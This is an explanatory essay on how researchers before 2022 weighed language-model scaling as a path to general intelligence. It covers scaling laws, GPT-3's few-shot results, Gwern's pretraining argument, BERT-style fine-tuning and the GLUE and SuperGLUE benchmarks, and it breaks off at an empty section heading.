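# How researchers judged the scaling of language models as a path to general intelligence before 2022

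## What were researchers being asked to judge?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the words "the capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". Between mid-2017 and the end of 2021, a handful of companies made models from one family of designs roughly a thousand times larger. The larger models wrote more convincing prose and handled more kinds of tasks, and researchers disagreed about how much further they would improve. Some thought further growth could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system able to do most intellectual tasks. Others expected the gains to run out, or held that a program that only predicts text could never reach AGI at any size.

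### Predicting the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it predicts each token in a text from the ones before it. The training procedure then slightly changes the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the correct token more probable next time. Loss measures how badly the model predicts, usually as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is about 0.69, and if it gives a probability of one tenth, the loss is about 2.3.

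This kind of training doesn't require anyone to label the text, because the next word is itself the answer. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described one such model, GPT-2, which was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. OpenAI explained that this training should teach a model useful skills because varied text contains demonstrations of many tasks. For example, a page that prints an English sentence beside its French translation demonstrates translation.

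All these models are based on the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. They wanted to replace recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. A transformer processes all the words of a training text at once, so training can be split efficiently across many graphics processors. At each position, it computes a weight for every other position available to it, based on how well the two match, and takes a weighted sum of the information at those positions. The network repeats this operation, called attention, through a stack of layers. Attention lets information pass between distant words in a single step. Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer for translation and trained their larger version in three and a half days on eight processors. When comparing variants, they remarked in passing that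 bigger models did better.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, estimated it for models like GPT-3 at about six operations per parameter per token of training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so training it took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. The same rule gives 5.3 × 10²⁰ for the larger version of BERT, Google's 2018 model, so GPT-3 took nearly 600 times as much compute.

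### One task, two methods

SST-2 was a standard test of how well a program could label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Researchers had two ways of getting a language model to do this.

The usual method was to pretrain a model on general text and then fine-tune it for a particular task. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained their model on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia by having it fill in masked words, whereas GPT-2 predicts the next word. They then added a small output layer, which turns the model's internal summary of a sentence into a label, and trained all the parameters on 67,000 labelled examples from film reviews. The larger BERT model labelled 94.9 per cent of the test sentences correctly. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors, but the resulting model could only label film reviews, so Devlin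 and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the pretrained model for question answering.

Few-shot prompting gives a model examples of a task in its prompt, without changing its parameters. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a prompt that labels "Subpar acting" Negative and "Beautiful film" Positive, then gives "Amazing" with its label left blank. GPT-3 predicts the next word, and the experimenter checks whether "Positive" or "Negative" is more probable. The experimenter can get a translation from the same model by changing the prompt. Brown and colleagues typically supplied between 10 and 100 examples. They used "one-shot" for a single example and "zero-shot" for an instruction with no examples.

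On the film-review test SST-2, Zhao and colleagues measured the full-sized GPT-3 at 71.6 per cent with no examples in the prompt, 93.3 with one and 95.6 with eight. With eight examples, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT did with 67,000, although the two teams may not have tested on the same sentences. Prompting did somewhat less well against fine-tuning on RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Eight examples brought GPT-3 to 66.2 per cent, while fine-tuned BERT had reached 70.1. Prompting was also sensitive to the order of the examples. When Zhao and colleagues changed only the order of four film-review examples given to a smaller GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters, accuracy ranged from 54.3 per cent, close to guessing, to 93.4.

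A score therefore meant something different under each method. A fine-tuned model's score reflects what it learned both in pretraining and from thousands of labelled examples afterwards, while a few-shot score depends partly on the prompt writer's skill and luck. Researchers who mostly fine-tuned were, to some extent, looking at different evidence from those who mostly prompted.

### The growth in size

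Brown and colleagues placed GPT-3 at the end of a line of ever larger transformers, several of which appeared within months of each other. In *Megatron-LM* (2019), Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA enlarged GPT-2's design to 8.3 billion parameters. A month later, Google's T5, described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), reached 11 billion. In February 2020, Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters in *Turing-NLG* and described it as the largest published model.

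| Published | Model | Developer | Parameters | Main use in the original work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer (larger version) | Google | 213 million | Translation |
| October 2018 | BERT (larger version) | Google | 340 million | Fine-tuning for separate tasks |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | Writing text; tasks by prompting |
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | NVIDIA | 8.3 billion | Tests of word prediction |
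| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion | Fine-tuning |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | Answers and summaries |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | Few-shot prompting |

Model size increased about 820-fold in the three years from the first row to the last, but the growth was uneven. nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who had written a good deal about transformers, pointed out that size hardly rose between the original transformer and BERT, and that the big jumps began with GPT-2. Growth continued after GPT-3. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (January 2022) describes a model from NVIDIA and Microsoft with three times as many parameters as GPT-3.

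Parameter counts are only a rough guide to the resources used to train a model. Some "mixture-of-experts" models had reached 100 billion parameters before GPT-3, but each uses only a small fraction of its parameters on any one input, and Brown and colleagues treated them as a separate line of work. GPT-3 has sixteen times as many parameters as T5 but took only about ten times the training compute, partly because T5 was trained on more than three times as much text. Microsoft noted that a model above 1.3 billion parameters would not fit on a single graphics processor, and Shoeybi and colleagues used 512 processors for theirs. Every model in the table came from a company.

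### Three claims in one argument

People who argued about "scaling" could mean any of three things, and often slid from one to another.

The most modest claim is that larger models improve predictably. Its main support came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which gave formulas for predicting a transformer's loss from its parameters, data or training compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such formulas as local fits to experiments rather than universal theorems, and adds that multiplying compute many times over may reduce loss only modestly. Many people extended the claim from loss to skills. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a discussion in which several participants expected models much larger than GPT-3 to be even better at learning from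 a few examples. This goes beyond the claim about loss, since Brown and colleagues had found fairly smooth gains with size on many tasks but not all. Someone could accept both claims without knowing how large a model would have to be to count as generally intelligent, or whether any size would be enough.

A stronger claim is that scale is a large part of the route to AGI, but not all of it. One version, the weak scaling hypothesis, is that general intelligence needs a great deal of compute and also algorithms that nobody has invented yet. The strongest claim, known as the strong scaling hypothesis, is that training ever larger networks of an existing design on enough varied data will produce general intelligence.

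The GPT-3 paper can be quoted accurately for or against scaling, because it addresses both whether scale helps and whether scaling prediction alone is enough. Brown and colleagues reported roughly predictable gains from scale, and concluded that very large language models "may be an important ingredient" of adaptable, general language systems. They also wrote that scaling up pure prediction "is likely to hit limits". They argued that the training objective treats every token as equally important, though some words matter far more than others. They added that a useful assistant may have to pursue goals as well as predict, and that text leaves out most of what people learn from seeing and handling things. They proposed supplementing prediction with training on human judgements, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or images.

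Sufficiency is also vague, because it depends on what counts as an existing method. Shoeybi and colleagues found that BERT's design performed worse as they enlarged it, until they rearranged some components inside each layer, a change few people would call a breakthrough. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. It was already an established technique in 2020, yet Brown and colleagues listed it among the additions that pure scaling would need. If a later system combined a huge pretrained model with reinforcement learning and did very well, one judge would count the result as support for the strong hypothesis and another as support for the weak one, even though they agreed on the facts.

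### Who was judging, and what they meant by "general"

Academic researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that tries to make computers handle human language, had worked on the problem longest. They measured progress mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions such as SST-2. Machine-learning researchers in industry built most of the large models, often for use in products. Microsoft, for example, hoped to summarise emails and improve its Office programs. Some laboratories, including OpenAI and DeepMind, said they aimed to build AGI. People also debated scaling on forums devoted to forecasting and AI safety, such as LessWrong, where nostalgebraist criticised GPT-3 and others replied that the model had confirmed an important prediction.

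These groups did not always talk to one another. Samuel Bowman, one of 19 current and former NLP researchers whose interviews Quanta Magazine published in 2025, recalled that the people in industry who did much of the early scaling work had never been close to academic NLP, which regarded them as outsiders. He also recalled that people assumed transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. Bowman was speaking from memory, and had by then moved from New York University to the AI company Anthropic. The groups could also overlap. In an essay that circulated on a forum, nostalgebraist claimed, a little grudgingly, to belong to the NLP community.

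These groups did not agree on a definition of general intelligence, either with each other or among themselves. When OpenAI wrote of "large, general language models" in 2019, "general" meant little more than useful for many tasks. Brown and colleagues used humans as their standard, because a person can learn a new language task from a brief instruction or a couple of examples. nostalgebraist set a more demanding test, which a model useful for many tasks could fail completely. GPT-3 could do simple sums, but nostalgebraist thought the sign of a general reasoning ability would be working out an invented arithmetic, in which the plus sign meant something else, from examples in the prompt.

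Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) did not define AGI in their survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, because they expected some respondents to object to any definition. They instead asked respondents to answer according to how they thought the community should use the term. Two respondents who expected the same machines could therefore give opposite answers. The survey did ask separately about two of the claims that public argument tended to merge. The first was that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI, and the second was that established techniques, scaled up with the resources this century might provide, could solve any important problem in NLP. Far more respondents agreed with the first. The second claim concerned NLP problems rather than AGI, so agreement with it is only an approximate measure of support for the strong scaling hypothesis.

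It is the best available survey of opinion, but it was conducted just after the period. Michael and colleagues collected the answers in May and June 2022, about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then, newer models such as Google's PaLM had given respondents more evidence than anyone had at the end of 2021. The results are based on 327 active researchers, of whom 73 per cent worked in universities and 22 per cent in industry, so they are a much better guide to opinion in academic NLP than in the laboratories that were building the largest models.

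## Why did some researchers expect larger language models to lead to general intelligence?

Supporters of the strong scaling hypothesis drew on the history of AI and on measurements of how loss falls as models grow. In early 2019, Richard Sutton and Scott Alexander published essays giving reasons to expect a great deal from computation and prediction, respectively. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, combined the two ideas after GPT-3 appeared in 2020.

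### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that make use of computation had been the most effective, by a large margin, in 70 years of AI research. Matuschak's notes on the essay, *Rich Sutton*, list chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision among the cases. Sutton attributed the pattern to the cost of computing, which had fallen exponentially for decades. Available computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the subject. Over a slightly longer period, much more computing power becomes available, and a general method that can use it overtakes the hand-built one. Sutton thought researchers were slow to accept this because they enjoy seeing their own understanding of a problem produce results.

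The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that human ingenuity was still necessary but had moved to a different part of the work. Convolutional networks, which had been very successful at labelling images, work well because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks also objected that these networks need enormous data sets, while people can learn from a handful of examples. He added that computing power was no longer getting cheaper at the old rate and that researchers ought to consider the total cost of a solution.

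Sutton's history is good evidence that methods able to use more computation tend to outperform others, but weaker evidence for the strong scaling hypothesis, which adds that researchers have already found the method they need. Sutton did not say that about language models. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page, describes the aim of his new company as agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us". A language model learns from what people have written, so a reader could accept Sutton's lesson and still think that predicting text was the wrong method to scale.

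### Alexander on the skills GPT-2 picked up

In *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence* (February 2019), Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, pointed out that GPT-2, which was trained to predict text, could also translate and summarise a little, though badly. Nobody had set out to teach it those skills. Alexander already thought intelligence was largely a matter of prediction, so he saw GPT-2 as a crude example of the right kind of system. He did not think it was close to human ability. (Roughly) Daily's *By far, the greatest danger of Artificial Intelligence is that people conclude* quotes his remark that a brain running at 5 per cent capacity was about as good as the best AI of 2019.

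Alexander's post reached critics as well as enthusiasts, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus mentions a podcast version of it in his Gradient essay *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. Marcus accepted that GPT-2 worked remarkably well in many ways and that building a system that could process so much text was a feat, but he did not think GPT-2 understood language. Alexander's argument also depends on a theory of the brain that many people dispute. Even readers who accepted the theory could not tell from GPT-2 how capable prediction would make later models, because its poor translations were consistent with either rapid progress or an early halt.

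### Gwern's pretraining argument

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern tried to explain why training models on prediction should lead to general intelligence. In Gwern's version of the strong scaling hypothesis, networks will develop more sophisticated behaviour as they grow, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all their tasks and data at once. Gwern compared this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up version of other primates' brains. Gwern wrote most of the essay in 2020 but has kept editing it, adding a note as late as October 2025, so the current page is not a reliable record of what anyone thought at the time.

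Gwern, who came to think that larger models could lead to general intelligence, recalls being highly sceptical of such claims in 2004 and, more recently, expecting gains to be fading by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 exceeded that size with no obvious slowdown in gains.

The essay's pretraining argument connects loss to intelligence. What people write depends on logic, cause and effect, and facts about history and physical objects, so a model can predict text better by learning about these things. It learns the easiest regularities first, because they help with nearly every character, and its remaining mistakes then concern harder matters. Gwern described this sequence in bits per character, where a model that knows nothing needs 8 bits to encode each character. He based his illustrative figures on watching networks that predict text one character at a time.

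| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and the use of punctuation and plurals |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Enough about word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns, and a few sentences at a time that sound human |
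| About 0.7 | Roughly what people achieve on the same task, in Gwern's estimate |

The possible gains shrink quickly towards the bottom of the table. Gwern gave the example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things". A model that knows "she" is right and "he" is wrong gains less than 0.02 bits per character, although any human reader would notice the mistake. Describing someone as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead affects average loss even less. Gwern concluded that the last fractions of a bit matter most, because a model can only gain them by keeping track of people, causes and arguments. On this view, a model that predicted every text as well as a person could, including mathematics tutorials and questions about ice cream in a freezer, would have to understand what it was predicting.

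Gwern used addition to explain why a model trained on enough text would eventually learn general methods instead of memorising its way to a low loss. A small network can store thousands of sums using less capacity than a general method for adding would need, so memorising works better at first. But an internet-sized collection of text contains too many sums to store, and at some point a general method needs less capacity to predict them. On this account, a large model needs large and varied data, because it could predict easy data using shortcuts.

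Gwern was not fully persuaded by this reasoning before GPT-3, and wrote that it felt "too much like a magic trick". Computer scientists know of several procedures that would produce intelligence in theory but would need computers larger than the universe. Predicting text might have been another such procedure. Useful training might have required more text than exists, or models far too large to build. The architecture might have been unable to represent abstract ideas. Or a model might have kept absorbing facts, lowering its loss a little each time, without ever learning to reason. Most of these doubts concern whether training could reach a low enough loss in practice, and by 2020 several teams had measurements relevant to that question.

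### How predictably did loss fall?

Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu made the first large set of measurements. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of data that roughly doubled in size at each step. In all four, the error followed a power law, so multiplying the data by a given factor always multiplied the error by the same fraction. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and its exponent gives the slope.

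Language models improved very slowly as they were given more data. Theory had suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1, but Hestness and colleagues measured about 0.066 for models that predict words. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 39,000 times as much data. The exponent for speech recognition was about 0.3, so ten times as much data halves the error. The researchers concluded that language models would need far more data to improve significantly. They also found that two quite different network designs had almost the same exponent. A better design reduced the loss at every amount of data but didn't make it fall faster as data increased. This fits Sutton's view that clever design brings a one-off gain, while greater scale keeps improving results.

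The largest language models in the Baidu experiments began to drift above the trend line. The team took this as a sign that the training needed more careful tuning, which usually closed much of the gap. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) pointed out that the Baidu results established a power law in data but did not show how well a model of a given size would perform, and it set out to predict error from model size and data together.

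*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, measured how the loss of transformers changed with scale. When neither data nor training time limited a model, its loss was (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. Each doubling of N lowered loss by about 5 per cent. The researchers fitted similar formulas for data and compute. The shape of the network mattered little by comparison. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on loss.

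These results partly supported both Sutton and Brooks. Among transformers, the shape researchers chose for a model mattered little compared with its scale. But when Kaplan and colleagues trained an older recurrent design on the same text, it matched transformers only on the early words of a passage and did worse on later ones. Progress through scaling transformers therefore also depended on researchers having invented attention.

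Researchers could also use the formulas to decide how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about five times larger, trained on about twice as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022 found that model size and data should instead grow in roughly equal proportion, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examined the disagreement.

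Brown and colleagues then used GPT-3 to extend the compute trend by a factor of 100 beyond the range in which OpenAI had found it, and saw at most a slight departure from the power law. This was a stronger result than the original fit, because a curve can fit existing data and still fail to predict new results.

Later in 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the pattern also held outside language. For *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, they trained transformers on images, video, pictures paired with captions, and mathematical problems. In every domain, loss followed a power law, usually with an added constant that no amount of scale would remove. As the compute budget increased, the best model size grew at nearly the same rate in every domain, which surprised the team. These results were encouraging evidence for people who hoped that one design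 could learn anything.

| Work | What the models predicted or classified | Range covered | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues (2017) | Text, translations, images, speech | Data varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000 | 0.066 for words, by data |
| Kaplan and colleagues (January 2020) | Text | 768 to 1.5 billion parameters; 22 million to 23 billion tokens; compute varied by a factor of about 100 million | 0.076 by size, 0.095 by data, 0.050 by compute |
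| Brown and colleagues (May 2020) | Text | 100,000 to 175 billion parameters | 0.048 by compute |
| Henighan and colleagues (October 2020) | Images, video, captions, mathematics | About 10,000 parameters to a billion or so | Mostly 0.10 to 0.19 by compute, for the removable part of the loss |

*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again reports approximate power laws in compute for next-token models, so the regularity has lasted. None of the teams had a satisfactory theory of why these relationships held, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that without one it was hard to know when to trust the power laws.

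### What did the formula predict for models beyond GPT-3?

The line fitted to the GPT-3 models is L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where L is the loss and C is training compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each). GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.73. For a model with a thousand times more compute, it predicts a loss of about 1.24.

A thousandfold increase in compute therefore lowers loss by 28 per cent. Gwern thought a fall of that size mattered a great deal, because of what had happened between GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the essay, GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and had gained striking new abilities in the process. A further fall of about 30 per cent might then bring similar gains.

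The comparison appears to mix two units, bits and nats. Gwern calculated the GPT-2 figure from the model's perplexity, which measures how many equally likely words the model is in effect choosing between. GPT-2's perplexity was about 10, and the base-2 logarithm of 10 is 3.32, so this figure is in bits. The GPT-3 formula is in nats, which use the natural logarithm, as Henighan and colleagues state when they repeat the formula. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.30. The formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to model size also gives 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2.

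GPT-3's loss was therefore about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, not half. This figure is approximate because the two models were predicting different text. GPT-2's loss is for WebText, a collection of web pages, whereas Brown and colleagues drew 60 per cent of GPT-3's training mix from a much broader crawl of the web and added books and Wikipedia. The correction does not clearly weaken Gwern's case, because if a fall of a quarter was enough to produce the new abilities, a further fall of 28 per cent looks more significant. But it does show how loosely people were reasoning about how much the loss had fallen.

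Differing units also obscure a conflict between Gwern's two estimates of human-level prediction, on which the pretraining argument relies. In the main text, Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character. The text that Kaplan and colleagues used had 4.3 characters per token, so this is roughly 2.1 nats per token, and GPT-3 had already done better, at 1.73. But in a footnote, Gwern guessed from scattered test results that GPT-3 made about twice as many errors as a person, which put the human level at 0.86 nats per token. To reach that level, the formula requires 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which Gwern thought would have cost about 10 trillion dollars in 2020 and perhaps a billion by 2038. Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible.

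The conversion is rough because the human figure comes from experiments in which people guessed different text one letter at a time. The first estimate implies that GPT-3 had already reached human-level prediction, while the second implies that it had not. If the first is roughly right, a model can match people's average loss without matching their reasoning, perhaps because its better knowledge of names, phrases and spelling offsets its mistakes about meaning. The pretraining argument requires human-level prediction of every text, including the difficult ones, and a model's average loss cannot show whether it has achieved that.

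### Did lower loss bring new abilities?

No formula linked a model's loss to particular skills. Gwern did not know what a model with a loss of 1.24 would be able to do, and knew of nobody who did, or who had predicted GPT-3's abilities in numbers. By December 2020, almost no researcher had been willing to say publicly which abilities a model with one trillion or ten trillion parameters would have.

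Some months earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had written that researchers still needed to find out whether lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks. They compared loss to the size of an economy. Total output may grow smoothly for decades, but the curve does not show which technologies are driving the growth. The comparison suggests that abilities can change greatly even when loss falls smoothly, but also that researchers cannot use the loss curve to predict which changes will occur.

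Critics could point to tests on which increasing scale seemed to bring little further improvement. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, which is hard because the answer depends on the whole paragraph. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues noted that the score rose by only 1.5 per cent when the largest models doubled in size, from Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG, and argued that further expansion of hardware and data was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues replied that GPT-3 had scored 76 per cent without being given any examples, 8 points above the previous best. One doubling had been too small a step to judge the trend by. But this settles the matter only for LAMBADA, which tests word prediction and so should follow loss more closely than most tasks.

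Henighan and colleagues studied the relationship more directly by training models to predict images pixel by pixel and then fine-tuning them to name the object shown. Beyond about ten million parameters, larger models hardly improved at predicting pixels, because they were already close to the lowest loss the team thought possible. But they kept getting better at naming objects, along a smooth power law. This is the best evidence from the period for Gwern's claim that the last fractions of a bit contain much of the meaning, although it concerns small images rather than reasoning in language.

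Henighan and colleagues' experiments with mathematics were less encouraging. They trained models on problems up to a certain level of difficulty and tested them on harder ones. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only to the extent that they also did better on the familiar ones. A large and a small model with the same loss on the training problems did about equally well on the harder test, so size gave no separate advantage in generalising. The experiments showed no sign that large models were beginning to generalise in a new way. A supporter of scaling could reply that loss was falling anyway, and that performance on harder problems was improving as it fell.

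### Could the data run out?

GPT-3's training used less than half of the filtered web pages that Brown and colleagues had collected, so the supply of text had not run out. The scaling laws themselves posed a more awkward limit. If developers followed the advice to increase model size much faster than data, the formula for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than the formula for data allowed, and at that point at least one of the formulas had to fail.

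Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two lines would cross at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of about 1.7 nats per token. They warned that these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and said the crossing was still many orders of magnitude away. Four months later, GPT-3's training compute was within a factor of three of their estimate. Gwern knew that the lines would cross, and made the forecast of 1.24 conditional on the trend lasting for another 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute. Even a 100-fold increase would go beyond the range that Kaplan and colleagues had given.

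Researchers could only guess what would happen where the compute and data curves crossed. Henighan and colleagues suggested that the compute curve would bend to follow the data curve, so that progress would continue more slowly. Kaplan and colleagues had raised a more drastic possibility, that a model at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in its text. Some of what people write is unpredictable however much a reader knows, and this unpredictability might account for almost all of a loss of 1.7. If so, GPT-3 had nearly finished learning from text, and the last bits that Gwern considered valuable did not exist. Henighan and colleagues tried to estimate the unpredictable part for language but could not, even with the results from GPT-3, because the curve had not yet begun to flatten.

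## How did fine-tuned models such as BERT become the standard measure of progress?

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but most academic NLP researchers judged models by their scores on labelled tests. From late 2018, the best scores came from models that developers had fine-tuned separately for each test. BERT made this standard practice. It also encouraged researchers to see a language model as a starting point for many narrow systems rather than as one system that might become general.

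### From word vectors to fine-tuning

Before 2018, researchers usually trained a new neural network for each language task. They often gave it ready-made word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A word had the same vector in every sentence, so "bank" had one vector for both the side of a river and the place that holds money. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, made each word's vector depend on the sentence around it. They trained one language model to predict the next word and another, reading backwards, to predict the previous one. They froze both models and fed their internal values for each word into existing systems for six tasks. The method, called ELMo, set records on all six. On SQuAD, where a program must find the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question, it raised the score from 81.1 to 85.8.

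ELMo still needed a purpose-built system for every task. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, adapted the language model itself. In the first stage of their method, ULMFiT, a model learns to predict the next word in 103 million words of Wikipedia. It then continues this training on text from the target task, such as film reviews without their labels. Finally, the researchers add a small classifier and train on labelled examples. They train only the last layer at first, then include the earlier layers one by one, so that the model doesn't lose what it learned in pretraining. With 100 labelled film reviews, ULMFiT matched a model trained from scratch on ten times as many.

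Later in 2018, OpenAI fine-tuned a transformer in a similar way. That model, now usually called GPT-1, was also pretrained to predict the next word, and it set new top scores on many sentence-level tests. For a few months, next-word prediction looked like the best way to pretrain a model.

### How BERT works

In a next-word model, each position can use only the words to its left. Devlin and colleagues thought this was a serious handicap in tests of understanding. In "the bank was too steep to climb", a left-to-right model processes "bank" before it reaches "steep", which shows what kind of bank it is. But researchers couldn't simply let a next-word model look in both directions, because information about each word would then pass through the layers to the position where the model was supposed to predict it.

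BERT's initial training consists of two exercises. In the first, the training program picks 15 per cent of the tokens at random, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. The program replaces 80 per cent of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol, swaps 10 per cent for random tokens and leaves 10 per cent unchanged. It doesn't mask them all because the mask symbol never appears in later tasks, so the model shouldn't learn to depend on it. In the other exercise, BERT receives two passages and predicts whether the second followed the first in the original document.

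The output layer that researchers add for fine-tuning depends on the task. For SQuAD, it scores every word of the passage as a possible start or end of the answer. Devlin and colleagues started from the pretrained model for each task, and for most tasks they went through the labelled examples three times. Fine-tuning the larger BERT on small data sets was sometimes unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions.

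BERT clearly beat GPT-1 on GLUE, a set of nine language tests, where the larger BERT scored 80.5 and GPT-1 scored 72.8. Devlin and colleagues had given the smaller BERT the same number of parameters as GPT-1, about 110 million, and it still averaged 79.6 on eight of the tests, against 75.1 for GPT-1. BERT had also learned from more text, so to isolate the effect of direction, they trained a left-to-right model on BERT's data and compared it with a version of BERT. Neither model was trained on BERT's second task, predicting whether one sentence followed another.

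| Test | Context from both sides | Context from the left only |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.6 | 92.1 |
| Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI) | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 87.9 | 77.8 |

The left-to-right model did worse on every test, slightly on three and much worse on two. Anyone choosing a method in late 2018 had good reason to think that next-word prediction was the weaker one. But all these tests required only a label or words already in a passage. Devlin and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that a left-to-right transformer can also generate text, which GLUE did not measure. Nobody compared how well the two kinds of model followed examples in a prompt, which later became the main use of GPT-3.

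### How the leaderboards worked

NLP researchers competed on scores long before BERT. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 of them about how the field had changed. Senior academics recalled a small community whose members judged one another's demonstrations by eye. In 1993 the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of analysed sentences, gave everyone the same target. One participant also credited Anthony Tether with the shift towards scores. He became director of the US defence research agency DARPA in 2001 and wanted measured results every year. Some participants regretted the change because funders had neglected ideas that did not score well immediately, including neural networks. Others said measurement had helped the field abandon methods that were elegant but worked badly.

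The interviews ran from November 2022 to May 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, so the participants were looking back with those systems in mind. Most worked at North American institutions, and all had published at least three papers in the area. Their accounts are a good source on the field's habits, but the group was too small and selective to show how common an opinion was.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) created *GLUE* to encourage general systems. They assembled nine existing English tests and set up a website that marked predictions, averaged the nine scores and ranked the entries. Several of the tests had secret answers to keep the competition fair. They included some tasks with few labelled examples, one with only 634, expecting these to favour models that shared knowledge between tasks. At first this seemed to work. The best system at launch, which trained on all the tasks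 together, scored 70.0, while the best set of separately trained models scored 66.5. But the rules did not require a single model to do everything, and BERT took the lead with a separate copy for each task, sharing only the pretraining between them.

Researchers nevertheless came to treat the average GLUE score as a measure of general progress. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2021 critique, objected that the designers' description of GLUE suggested that success on its particular tasks was at least a step towards fully solving language understanding.

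Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how well people did on GLUE. They paid crowdworkers to practise on 20 examples of each task and then label up to 500 test questions, and took the majority answer of five workers for each question. The workers averaged 87.1. By early July 2019, about 15 months after GLUE appeared, the model XLNet had reached 88.4. Part of the models' advantage came from training on many examples labelled in the same way as the test. BERT, fine-tuned on 364,000 examples, beat the workers by more than 12 points at judging whether two Quora questions meant the same thing. The workers had seen only 20 examples, and Nangia and Bowman had found it hard to write them short instructions that matched the official labels.

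Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) offered a harder replacement for GLUE in *SuperGLUE*. They asked other researchers to suggest tasks, received about 30 proposals, and discarded those on which a BERT-based system already did well or untrained people did badly. In one of the eight tasks they chose, the system reads a statement such as "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and must choose whether the cause was the sun rising or someone cutting the grass. Across the tasks, BERT averaged 69.0, or 71.5 with extra training on related data, while people averaged 89.8. To stop entrants from tuning their systems to the hidden answers, Wang and colleagues limited each entrant to six submissions a month.

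### How fast did models catch up with people?

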